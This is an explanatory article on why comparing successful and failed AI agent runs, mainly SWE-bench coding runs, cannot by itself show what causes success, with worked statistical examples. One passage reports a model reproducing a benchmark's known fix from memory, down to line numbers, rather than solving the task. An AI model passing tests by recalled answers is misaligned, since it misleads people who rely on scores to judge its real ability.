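# Comparing successful and failed AI agent runs: what the differences show, and why they do not show what causes success

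## Agent runs, recorded outcomes and the question of cause

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, reading the results and acting again. Each attempt leaves a record. To learn what makes agents succeed, researchers often sort these records by whether the attempt solved its task, then compare how the agent behaved in each group. If the agent checked its work more often in the successful group, checking may help, but the comparison alone can't establish that. Whether checking helps is a question for causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone changed something, rather than what tends to occur together.

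Most of the evidence comes from agents that repair software, and testing is a useful example of their behaviour. A test is a short program that runs part of the code under repair and checks or prints the result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why writing its own tests might or might not help a coding agent. A test can expose a case that the agent overlooked or help it find the faulty code. But an agent that writes a test based on a wrong idea of what the program should do may then change code that was already correct, and every test uses up steps and money.

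### From a bug report to a verdict

Django is a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that two of Django's username checks accept names ending in a line break. Both checks compare the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so these names pass. The symbol `\Z` matches only at the very end, and the developers fixed the bug by replacing `$` with `\Z` in two lines of code.

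This episode is now a task, django-11099, in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 Python projects. They looked for accepted code changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. They kept the text of each issue and a snapshot of the repository (all of the project's code) from before the fix. The agent gets both and has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

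The benchmark's software then applies the patch to the snapshot and runs two sets of tests hidden from the agent. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch patches that break something else. For the username bug, a test of the first kind in Django's own test file checks that each validator rejects a name ending in a line break. If the patch applies and every test in both sets passes, the run counts as *resolved*. Otherwise it counts as *unresolved*, even if the patch fixes the reported bug and breaks only one old test.

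SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague issue texts and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and the task was excluded if any one of them reported a serious problem.

The screening missed some flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in the tests or issue text of more than half. In one task, the hidden tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. A model may also reproduce a memorised fix rather than work one out. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of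 the username task, the model reproduced the developers' fix, down to the line numbers. "Resolved" therefore means that a patch passed the hidden tests, which is close to, but not the same as, the agent working out a correct repair. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, but the large public archive of runs still gives researchers who study behaviour a practical reason to use it. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, could draw on complete archives from 107 systems.

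### What happens in between

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair software, it needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools, instructions and feedback. The scaffold sends the model the issue and instructions. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs it in a copy of the repository, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop continues until the model submits its patch or reaches a limit on steps or cost. In mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that SWE-bench uses to compare models, the only tool is a command line.

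Writers use these words differently. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls the scaffold a "harness" and, strictly speaking, reserves "agent" for the model-driven loop. For questions about success rates, it is safer to count the model and the scaffold together as the *agent*, because changing either can change the results. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of the benchmark depended heavily on the scaffold.

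A *run*, or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task, recorded as a sequence of the agent's actions and the responses it received. Johnson and Helm print parts of one run on the username task. The agent looked for the validators in a directory that did not exist, then found the right file and changed the pattern in both places. It wrote two test scripts, which crashed because it had not configured Django's settings. A third script, which tested the patterns without Django, ran and rejected the bad username, and the agent submitted its patch. It never ran Django's existing tests. A second system, given the same task, compared the old and new patterns in a quick check, edited the same two lines, and ran Django's existing tests for user accounts, all 494 of which passed.

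Both systems ended with the same edit to the validators. They followed Grosse's original suggestion, which, unlike the developers' fix, also replaces the symbol at the start of the pattern, though the two fixes behave identically here. The hidden tests would check the same repaired code in both cases, so their results could hardly distinguish the runs, even though one agent wrote three test scripts of its own and the other relied mainly on tests that people had written.

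This is the basic reason for looking inside runs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs that both resolve another task from the benchmark, one in 10 steps with no failed actions and the other in 49 steps with repeated failures and recoveries. A developer choosing between those agents would want to know about the difference. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more broadly that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in practice, which requires studying patterns across many runs as well as counting successes. Choosing an agent or predicting how it will behave doesn't require a claim about cause, but improving an agent does, because it involves changing something.

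### Three questions about one behaviour

Let B be the behaviour of interest, here that the agent writes at least one test during the run, and let Y be success, here that the run counts as resolved. The question "Do tests go with success?" can mean several things.

P(B|Y), the probability of B given Y, is the share of resolved runs in which the agent wrote a test. P(Y|B) turns this around and gives the share of runs with a test that ended up resolved. People mix these up easily, and the numbers can be far apart. An agent that writes tests in nearly every run will have written tests in nearly all of its successes, however few successes there are. The two are connected by Bayes' rule,

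P(Y|B) = P(B|Y) × P(Y) / P(B),

so anyone who has the full set of records can work out both. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of models and scaffolds, uses both directions. For behaviours that might improve an agent's chances, its analysts ask how common the behaviour is given the outcome, because differences in the overall success rate disturb that figure less. For failure modes they ask how often runs with the problem fail.

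The last quantity is P(Y|do(B)), the share of runs that would succeed if someone made the agent write a test in every run. The "do" marks an intervention. This quantity cannot be calculated from the first two alone, because it concerns runs that mostly never took place.

Statisticians make this precise with *potential outcomes*. For one agent and one task, let Y(1) be the result if the agent writes a test and Y(0) the result if it doesn't, with 1 for resolved and 0 for unresolved. Both are well-defined questions about the same attempt, but any actual run answers only one of them. If the agent wrote a test, the record contains Y(1), and Y(0) remains unknown. Here are four invented tasks with both values filled in, as no researcher could ever fill them in:

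| Task | Y(1), with a test | Y(0), without | What the agent did | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | wrote a test | resolved |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | wrote a test | resolved |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | wrote none | unresolved |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | wrote none | resolved |

Three runs succeeded and two of those had a test, so P(B|Y) is two thirds. Both runs with a test succeeded, so P(Y|B) is 100%. The Y(1) column has three successes in four, so P(Y|do(B)) is 75%. This is lower than P(Y|B) because making the agent write tests on every task would include task 3, which it fails with or without a test.

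P(Y|B) is the average of Y(1) over the runs in which the agent wrote a test, while P(Y|do(B)) is the average of Y(1) over all runs. The two agree if the runs with tests are a fair sample of all runs, as they would be, apart from chance differences, if a coin flip had decided whether the agent wrote a test in each run. In ordinary records, whether a run includes a test depends on the agent's own course of action. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, makes the same point about agents that can look up stored instructions, called skills. Comparing the success of runs that looked something up with that of runs that didn't is a well-defined calculation, but it compares two groups that the agent selected, and Zhang classes it as descriptive.

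### What counts as the effect

The *effect* of a behaviour is the difference in success rate between making the behaviour happen and preventing it, on the same tasks with the same agent. In the invented table, the effect is 75% minus 50%, or 25 percentage points, but the success rates of the recorded runs with and without tests differ by 50 points.

The table simplifies by treating each result as fixed. A language model normally generates text by sampling, which means that it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one. An early difference of a few words can lead to another command, then another patch, so the same agent can resolve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. SWE-bench set it to zero in its earlier mini-SWE-agent comparisons for models that allow this, but now leaves it unset.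 Some variation can remain even at zero, and Zhang lists the systems that serve the model and the environment in which it acts as further sources of randomness. On a real task, then, Y(1) and Y(0) each have a probability of success. An agent might resolve a task 70% of the time with a test and 60% without, an effect of 10 percentage points on that task. Repeated runs can help to estimate such rates, but they cannot show what the first run would have produced under the other condition.

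"Making the behaviour happen" is still vague. Researchers could instruct the agent to write tests or insert a finished test into its run, and these might have different effects. The exact quantity a study sets out to estimate is its *estimand*, which specifies the change, the runs it applies to and the outcome measured. Zhang borrows a fuller checklist from a guideline for clinical trials: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events that interfere with the treatment, and the summary figure. For the testing question, suppose a given model attempts the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under mini-SWE-agent, both with instructions to write new tests and with instructions not to. One estimand would be the difference in the share of tasks it resolves, counting every run, even those in which the agent ignores the instruction. If the researchers dropped the runs in which the agent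 ignored the instruction, they would be estimating a different quantity.

Chen and colleagues define a test as a new Python file whose name starts with "test" or ends in "_test.py" or "tests.py". Two of the three scripts in the username run qualify, but simple_test_validators.py does not. The second system's quick comparison of the patterns would not count either, because it left no new file.

A *confounder* influences both the behaviour and the outcome, and so links them even if neither affects the other. For example, the issue in another of the benchmark's tasks reports that a function called kernS crashes, and includes the exact line of input that crashes it. An agent can paste that line into a script and have a test with little extra work. The line also makes the bug easier to understand and fix, whether or not the agent writes a test. If many issues are like this, runs with tests will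 succeed more often partly because their issues were clearer.

A *post-treatment variable*, such as the length of a run, is determined after the change under study, so the change may have affected it. If researchers instruct an agent to write tests, it will probably take more steps, and some runs may reach the step limit as a result. A researcher who then compares only runs of similar length, to make the comparison fairer, is selecting runs by something the instruction changed. Matching runs on a confounder, such as the clarity of the issue, removes a distortion, but matching them on length can introduce one or hide part of the effect being measured.

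## What a split by success and failure describes

An *outcome-stratified comparison* sorts finished runs by whether they succeeded and asks how much of some behaviour each group contains. Let M be the measure of that behaviour in a single run. M can be 1 or 0, for whether the agent wrote a test file, or a quantity, such as how often it ran one. The comparison is

D = (average of M over resolved runs) − (average of M over unresolved runs).

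When M is 1 for runs that show the behaviour and 0 for runs that don't, D is the share of successes that show it minus the share of failures that do. The gap in success rates between runs with and without the behaviour always has the same sign as D, but it can be much larger or smaller.

A test of whether D could be due to chance has to account for repeated runs of the same task. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 169 tasks in phone apps, each with a brief and a detailed version of the instructions. Their benchmark, GraceBench, therefore has 22 runs of every task, 3,718 in all. If an app has a confusing menu, all 22 runs of a task may go wrong there, and a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. To avoid this, they resample whole tasks. They draw 169 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keep all the runs of each one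 and recalculate D. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the range of uncertainty.

### Test files in 3,000 coding runs

Chen and colleagues made this comparison for test writing. They took the best-ranked model from each of the six leading model families on the December 2025 mini-SWE-agent leaderboard. Each model has one run on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 3,000 runs. The scaffold's default instructions suggest testing but let the agent decide whether, when and how to do it. The researchers' software finds test files by searching the recorded commands for ones that write a whole file, then keeping the files with test-like names.

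Dividing their counts gives these shares of runs with at least one test file:

| Model | Tasks resolved | Share of resolved runs | Share of unresolved runs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 84.9% | 79.7% | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 63.6% | 57.4% | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% | −0.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% | +1.1 |
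| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 92.3% | 82.5% | +9.8 |
| All six together | 67.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | −1.6 |

Test writing varies far more between models than between resolved and unresolved tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote a test file in 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues describe each model's rates for resolved and unresolved tasks as similar, which seems fair for most of the six models. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, the gaps for Claude and Gemini are little more than one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. DeepSeek's gap is about three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

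The bottom row shows how pooling the models can mislead. For five of the six models, test files are more common among successes, but in the combined figures they are slightly more common among failures. Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek almost always write tests and account for 578 of the 976 failures, so the pooled failures contain many test files because they include many runs by those three models.

Resolved and unresolved runs differ more in how often agents ran their tests, which averaged 6.45 times per unresolved issue and 4.82 times per resolved one. An earlier version of the paper also reports when agents wrote tests, measured as a share of the run's steps. Agents wrote their first test file 40% of the way through resolved runs and 37% of the way through unresolved ones, and their last at 78% and 80%, respectively. The timing again varies more between models than between outcomes. Gemini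 did all its test writing within about 15% of a run, whereas MiniMax spread it over more than half.

Much of this "testing" consists of printing values to look at them. Across the five models other than GPT-5.2, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print something the program computed and 8,796 that check a condition automatically. All five models wrote more print statements per task in unresolved runs than in resolved ones. The difference in automatic checks varied by model. MiniMax wrote more of them in resolved runs (7.36 per task, compared with 4.66 in unresolved runs), while Kimi wrote fewer (2.87 compared with 3.58).

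An agent that can't find a bug may well run more tests and print more values, so we would expect some of these differences even if testing were useful. Chen and colleagues state that their comparisons "do not estimate a causal effect", and they test for one separately by changing the agents' instructions.

The test-file counts depend on the detection rule, even when they are used only to describe the runs. An agent can check its work without leaving a new test file, as in the second run on the username bug, and the rule also misses files that the agent creates indirectly. GPT-5.2 may therefore check its work much more often than the 2.4% figure suggests. The earlier version of the paper reports test files in 3 of GPT-5.2's runs, and the current version reports them in 12. Both versions give the model 359 resolved tasks, so the detection rule probably changed rather than the runs.

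### Averages over some of the runs

Some averages cover only the runs that show the behaviour at all. This is a sensible way to measure how much an agent tests once it has started, but the result is easy to misread as describing all runs. In the earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that Gemini's resolved runs with test files had 2.02 of them on average, and its unresolved runs with test files had 2.16. When runs without a test file are included as zeros, the averages are 1.28 for resolved runs and 1.22 for unresolved ones. The order reverses because a larger share of the resolved runs had a test file.

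GraceBench has the same problem, and there it affects how models are ranked. Zhang, Liang and colleagues map each app as a graph whose points are screens and whose lines are the actions that lead from one screen to another. For each task, they mark the part of the graph that leads to the goal. An AI evaluator then labels every step in a video of the run as on the path, off it, returning to it, or making no progress. People checked the labels on a 10% sample.

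With detailed instructions, agents strayed in 31% of their steps in failed runs and 9% in successful ones. Loops, in which the agent repeats itself without making progress, occurred in 65% of failures and 21% of successes. Even so, 51% of the successful runs, under either kind of instruction, contained a detour or a loop.

The benchmark's score for *recovery ability* gives an agent credit each time it returns to the path, with more credit for returning sooner. The score leaves out runs in which the agent never strays. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven models, 64%, and the lowest recovery score, 0.45 out of 1 with detailed instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest recovery score, 0.70, and succeeded in 34% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol may be bad at recovering, or it may avoid the easy mistakes and so have mostly hard ones to recover from. The score can't distinguish these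 explanations, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that it depends on how difficult each agent's errors are.

Averages that include runs with no tool calls can also mislead. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) ran eight model configurations on 206 tasks involving email, calendars and similar office tools. OpenAI's o3 averaged more tool calls when it failed (7.06) than when it passed (4.63), while GPT-5 averaged fewer when it failed (1.52) than when it passed (3.02). But GPT-5 made no calls in 71 of its 163 failures. Excluding those raises its average for failures to about 2.7, which removes most of the gap. Reporting the share of runs with any calls, and the number of calls in those runs, would separate failures in which the agent used tools from those in which it didn't.

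### Deciding which runs to read

Nobody can read thousands of runs closely, but comparing successful runs with failed ones can help researchers decide where to start. Shu and colleagues built TraceProbe for this purpose. It converts records from different scaffolds into a common list of actions and applies fixed rules to find named patterns. Their main collection has 2,500 runs, from five pairings of a model with a scaffold on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

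The pattern that held up best was the *search loop*, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test in between. It occurred in 41.1% of resolved runs and 56.1% of failed ones. These figures imply that about 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. Loops also became more common with difficulty, rising from 34.2% of runs on tasks that take a developer under 15 minutes to 67.6% on tasks that take over an hour. A search loop is therefore a reasonable sign of a hard task but a poor predictor of failure, since roughly two thirds of the runs that contained one still succeeded. Shu and colleagues call the comparison "descriptive rather than causal".

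TraceProbe can also show an engineer where to start reading a failed run. Shu and colleagues lined up failed runs with another agent's successful run on the same task and looked for the first point at which the failed run worked on a different function in the code. The median was about 20 steps before the end. This departure from the successful run might be harmless, however.

Another TraceProbe rule flags runs that end without a recognised command to test or validate the code. It flagged 63.2% of resolved runs and 58.2% of failed ones, so by this measure the successful agents were slightly more careless. But the label may reflect errors in how TraceProbe recognises checks. About 38% of runs ended with a recognised validation command, yet in each of the five pairings, at most 4.4% of runs contained one that counted as passing. Either the agents' checks almost never passed, or the software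 often failed to detect when they did.

Comparing many behaviours increases the risk of finding a "significant" difference by chance. With 20 unrelated behaviours that don't differ at all between successes and failures, the chance of at least one such finding at the usual 5% level is 64%. Chen and colleagues guard against this with Holm's correction. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until a result misses its threshold. Zhang, Liang and colleagues make no such adjustment to their interval estimates in GraceBench and call those comparisons exploratory.

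Another protection is to keep the rules unchanged and test them on new data. Shu and colleagues did this with 1,330 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Of the eight patterns that their main rules detect, only three differed in the same direction as before, all more common in failures: search loops, repeated reading of the same file, and making many edits without a written plan. The other five reversed direction, though one of them had originally been almost equally common in successes and failures. Someone who had built a new scaffold around all eight patterns would have put much of the effort into differences specific to one benchmark.

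Failures that several agents share can also point to faults in the benchmark. In EmailBench, four of the configurations failed the same 117 tasks. Singh and colleagues treat these tasks as candidates for inspection, because the agents' tools, the data or the grading could be responsible. In one of the failures, an agent sorting unread mail into folders moved some messages, listed them again, created the same folders again and ran out of turns after 29 calls. The simulated mailbox always displays the original messages, whatever the agent has done with them, so an agent that checks its progress will find that nothing has moved. Judged by a count of tool calls, the agent was repeating itself, but Singh and colleagues could not separate the effect of poor planning from that of the unchanging display.

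They also found 54 tasks that the test set-up didn't properly support. Some needed tools that the agents lacked, and others involved a user whose mailbox was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of these tasks and 28.3% of the rest, although one would expect the unsupported tasks to have the lowest pass rates. A language model was the only grader for 42.6% of the unsupported tasks, compared with 13.2% of the rest, so lenient grading is one possible explanation. A researcher who began by asking what the successful agents did well could have missed this.

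### Turning a difference into a suggestion

A difference between successes and failures can also suggest what to try next. In *How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions about surgical images using two tools, one that outlines objects in the image and one that searches a medical library. The average number of tool calls was almost the same in successful attempts (2.32) and failed ones (2.36), so it gives no hint of what to try. The use of each tool differed more. Agents used the image tool in 56.4% of successes and 69.8% of failures, and searched the library in 71.8% of successes and 65.0% of failures.

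The agents chose their tools by task, so that pattern is not a good reason to discourage outlining. They outlined objects in 95% of attempts at questions about which instrument was doing what to which tissue, and every model did very badly on those questions without tools. When the researchers compared each attempt with the average for its task, the negative link between success and using both tools largely disappeared, and searching became positively linked with success. More searching is therefore still worth trying. In a separate comparison with the tools switched on and off, all five models tested were better at recognising instruments and actions with the tools on, but results for judging surgical skill were mixed. Both tools were switched together, so this comparison doesn't show what searching contributes.

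*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) automates the step of turning differences between runs into suggestions. A supervisor model learns to direct a second model, whose weights stay fixed, and can draw on a library of short pieces of strategic advice called "atomic tips". To write a new tip, the system compares one successful and one failed run on the same question, concentrating on the steps with a high importance score. This score is the probability that the supervisor gave to its action before the result was known, divided by the probability that a companion model gives to the same action once the result is known. A score far from 1 means that knowing the result greatly changes the probability given to the action.

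Because both runs concern the same question, its difficulty can't explain why one succeeded. The runs may still differ at many steps, partly by luck, so a new tip is a guess about which difference mattered. Zhang, Shen and colleagues test these guesses collectively by removing parts of the system and measuring performance again. This can show whether an evolving library helps, but not whether any particular tip does. The system drops weak tips based on its estimate of the reward for the runs that used them, and those are again runs that the agent selected.

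### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Patterns that are common in failures can also serve as alarms while an agent is still working. Researchers often grade such alarms by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) lists several recent results. Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.941 on telecoms tasks and 0.799 on coding runs, though they used complete runs. Shi and colleagues used unfinished runs and reduced the number of steps by 13–26%. Wang and colleagues restarted runs that looked unpromising and used 14.6–20.4% less text, but their method raised a false alarm in 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

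A developer who wants to save money by stopping runs that are going to fail mostly needs an accurate alarm, and hardly needs to know why the runs fail. But using the same alarm to try to rescue runs can lower the success rate. Suppose that 30 runs in 100 are going to fail, and that an alarm goes off in 24 of them and in 14 of the other 70. The alarm is right in 24 of 38 cases, but if interrupting the agent rescues 3 of the 24 and derails 7 of the 14, the agent succeeds 66 times instead of 70.

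*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports this problem in practice. In its experiments, a second model acts as a critic, watching the agent and stepping in when it expects a failure. Some agents handle these interruptions with little side effect, while others lose a line of reasoning that had been correct. Even if the critic had known exactly which runs would fail, stepping in would have raised success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent mid-run can also disrupt it. When interruptions did more harm than good, letting the runs finish and choosing among the results worked better.

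*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that an alarm for coding agents can also be accurate merely because it recognises hard tasks or weak models. If the task is beyond the model, starting again won't help, whereas a run that failed through bad luck may well succeed on a second attempt. The paper proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. The number of attempts must be equal because a retry is an extra chance, and some retries would succeed even if the runs to repeat were chosen at random.

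### Ranking events in failed programs

Programmers compared successful and failed program runs before AI agents existed. In *statistical debugging*, software records events inside a program over many runs, some of which crash or give a wrong result, and ranks the events by how strongly they are associated with failure. The events are usually *predicates*, conditions that are true or false at some point in the program, such as "this variable is zero".

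Liblit and colleagues gave an influential version in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005). For a predicate P, let F(P) be the number of failed executions in which P was true at least once, and S(P) the number of successful ones. Their starting point is the failure rate when P is true:

Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P)).

The failure rate alone also flags conditions that did not cause the crash. Suppose that a program takes a wrong branch, sets a counter to zero there, and crashes two lines later. Every execution that takes this branch crashes, so the condition "the counter is zero" has a failure rate of 100%. Liblit and colleagues therefore subtract Context(P) from the failure rate. Context(P) is the failure rate among all executions that reached the line where the program checks P, whether P was true or false. Every execution that reached the counter's line was already going to crash,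 so Context(P) is also 100% and the condition's score is zero.

The subtraction removes only one kind of misleading association with failure. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold treated the problem as confounding in *Causal Inference for Statistical Fault Localization* (2010). A line of code may be associated with failure only because a faulty decision earlier in the program leads the program to run it. They used the program's structure to identify the decision that controls each line, and estimated the line's effect on failure with that decision held constant. The review *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) lists about a dozen studies that use causal inference to locate faults. One of them, *Inforence* (2017), uses propensity-score matching to compare executions that ran a given statement with executions that didn't but had a similar estimated probability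 of running it.

Debugging has an advantage over agent research because a program's code shows which events can influence which. Even so, *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) argues that statistical debugging fails to separate predicates that cause a failure from those that merely accompany it. Its method, AID, uses recorded executions to identify suspected predicates, then intervenes in the program by injecting faults that alter a suspected predicate to test whether the failure depends on it.

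## Why the split cannot fix the size or sign of an effect

Suppose that a researcher sorts 1,000 runs and finds that agents wrote tests in 31% of the successes and 71% of the failures. The obvious conclusion is that writing tests does harm. But agents that benefit from testing can produce exactly these figures, and so can agents for which testing makes no difference. The argument runs as follows:

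1. For a behaviour that a run either shows or doesn't, the split yields four counts: runs with the behaviour that succeeded, runs with it that failed, and the same two counts for runs without it.
2. Different causal structures, meaning different accounts of what influences what, can yield the same four counts.
3. Those structures can imply different effects of the behaviour.
4. The four counts therefore do not determine the effect.

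By definition, the split yields only these counts. One invented table is enough to show that structures with the same counts can differ in their effects.

### Three explanations of one table

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote tests | 210 | 230 | 440 | 47.7% |
| Wrote no tests | 464 | 96 | 560 | 82.9% |

If the researcher decided at random which runs would include tests, the gap between the two success rates would estimate the effect of testing, which would be to lower the success rate by about 35 percentage points.

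Now suppose the agents decide for themselves whether to write tests. Their first patch is sound in 600 runs and wrong in 400. Agents with a sound patch write tests 20% of the time and succeed 95% of the time, with or without tests. Agents with a wrong patch write tests 80% of the time, perhaps because they already see signs of a problem. Testing sometimes exposes the mistake, so these agents succeed 30% of the time with tests and 10% without.

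| First patch | Tests | Runs | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | yes | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Sound | no | 480 | 456 | 24 |
| Wrong | yes | 320 | 96 | 224 |
| Wrong | no | 80 | 8 | 72 |

The runs with tests add up to 210 successes and 230 failures, and the runs without them to 464 and 96, the same four counts as before. But if every agent tested, 570 of the runs with a sound patch and 120 of those with a wrong one would succeed, or 69% overall. If no agent tested, 570 and 40 would succeed, or 61%. Testing now raises the success rate by 8 points. The agents that test look worse in the records because 73% of them started from a wrong patch, compared with 14% of the agents that don't test.

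The table is also consistent with testing having no effect. Suppose the first patches and the decisions about testing stay the same, but 91.4% of runs with a sound first patch and 31.3% of runs with a wrong one succeed, whether or not the agent runs tests. The four counts would then be the same, apart from rounding.

The split can also show no difference when there is an effect. In the example where testing helps, suppose the agents instead write tests in 310 of the runs with a sound patch and 250 of the runs with a wrong one. About 66% of runs now succeed with tests and about 66% without, and tests appear in 56% of the successes and 56% of the failures. The effect is still 8 points, because the success rates for each kind of run, with and without tests, have not changed. A researcher who saw no difference and told the agents to stop testing to save money would lose 8 successes in every 100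 runs compared with having them always test.

Such reversals also happen in real data. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) retells a 1986 case in which surgeons treated kidney stones with either open surgery or a small puncture. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the puncture in 83%. But open surgery did better for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had used it on 77% of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and only 24% of those with small stones.

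*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of questions: what tends to occur with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. It proves, roughly, that information from one layer almost never settles the questions in a higher layer. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Researchers can sometimes infer the effect of an intervention from observations, but only if they already know part of the causal structure, such as which variables influence which.

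### What the table can still rule out

The four counts do carry some information about the effect. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Manski (1990) worked out how much, assuming nothing about why some units received a treatment and others didn't.

In the invented table, 440 runs included tests, and 210 of them succeeded. Nobody knows how the other 560 runs would have gone with tests. Always testing would give between 210 successes in 1,000 runs (21%), if all 560 had failed, and 770 (77%), if all 560 had succeeded. Without tests, 464 of those 560 runs succeeded, and the other 440 could have added anywhere from 0 to 440 successes, so never testing would give a success rate between 46.4% and 90.4%. The effect of testing is the rate for always testing minus the rate for never testing, so it lies between 21.0 − 90.4 = −69.4 and 77.0 − 46.4 = +30.6 percentage points.

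The effect is +30.6 points, the upper end of the interval, only if tests caused all 210 successes in the runs that had them and would have prevented all 96 failures in the runs that didn't. Tests would then help 306 runs and harm none. The effect is −69.4 points, the lower end, only if tests caused all 230 failures in the runs that had them and would have caused all 464 successful runs without them to fail. Tests would then harm 694 runs and help none. Every run belongs to one of these two groups, so the two counts always add up to the total, and the interval for any table of this kind is 100 points wide and contains zero.

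The real data give intervals just as wide. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner had the largest gap among the six models that Chen and colleagues studied. Regrouping their counts by whether the model wrote a test file shows that it resolved 62.7% of tasks when it did (277 of 442) and 39.7% when it did not (23 of 58). Without assumptions, the effect of writing a test file on the resolution rate could be anything from −37.6 to +62.4 percentage points.

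Ding's textbook describes such bounds as often uninteresting in practice because they tend to include zero. Molinari is more positive about them in the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). Without data, a researcher knows only that the effect lies between −100 and +100 points, and the table halves that range. In the invented example, the table rules out a 40-point increase in the success rate from testing. Molinari also recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the interval.

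For example, suppose that agents tend to write tests in runs that would go worse with or without them. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) lists this condition, *monotone treatment selection*, among several that tighten Manski's bounds. Under this condition, the runs without tests would have succeeded at least 47.7% of the time with tests, which is the rate for the tested runs. The runs with tests would have succeeded at most 82.9% of the time without them, which is the rate for the untested runs. This narrows the interval for the effect to between −35 points, the recorded gap, and +31 points. If the researcher also assumes that writing a test never lowers a run's chance of success, the interval becomes 0 to +31, but only because that assumption rules out a negative effect.

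### Sorting by outcome is not the flaw

Grouping runs by what the agents did, instead of by whether they succeeded, does not solve the problem. In the invented table, the success rates of runs with and without tests are 47.7% and 82.9% under all three explanations, so comparing these rates doesn't separate the explanations either. The problem therefore does not come from sorting runs by an outcome that is only known at the end.

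The *odds ratio* makes the point exactly. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They are 210/230 = 0.91 with tests and 464/96 = 4.83 without, and dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 0.19. Now sort by outcome. The odds that a run included tests are 210/464 = 0.45 among successes and 230/96 = 2.40 among failures, and the ratio is again 0.19. Both calculations reduce to

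(210 × 96) / (230 × 464),

so the association is the same whichever way one reads the table.

Medical researchers rely on this symmetry in *case-control studies*, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't and look back at what each group was exposed to. In an example from Cornfield's *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, 60 of 63 physicians with lung cancer smoked and 3 didn't. Of 43 physicians without lung cancer, 32 smoked and 11 didn't. The odds ratio is (60 × 11) / (3 × 32), or about 6.9. The proportion of smokers with cancer, 60 of 92, doesn't measure how often smokers get it, because the researchers chose how many patients to include. *Authors' Reply* (Rosendaal and Reitsma, 2006) explains that a case-control study cannot estimate the risks directly, so researchers usually report an odds ratio.

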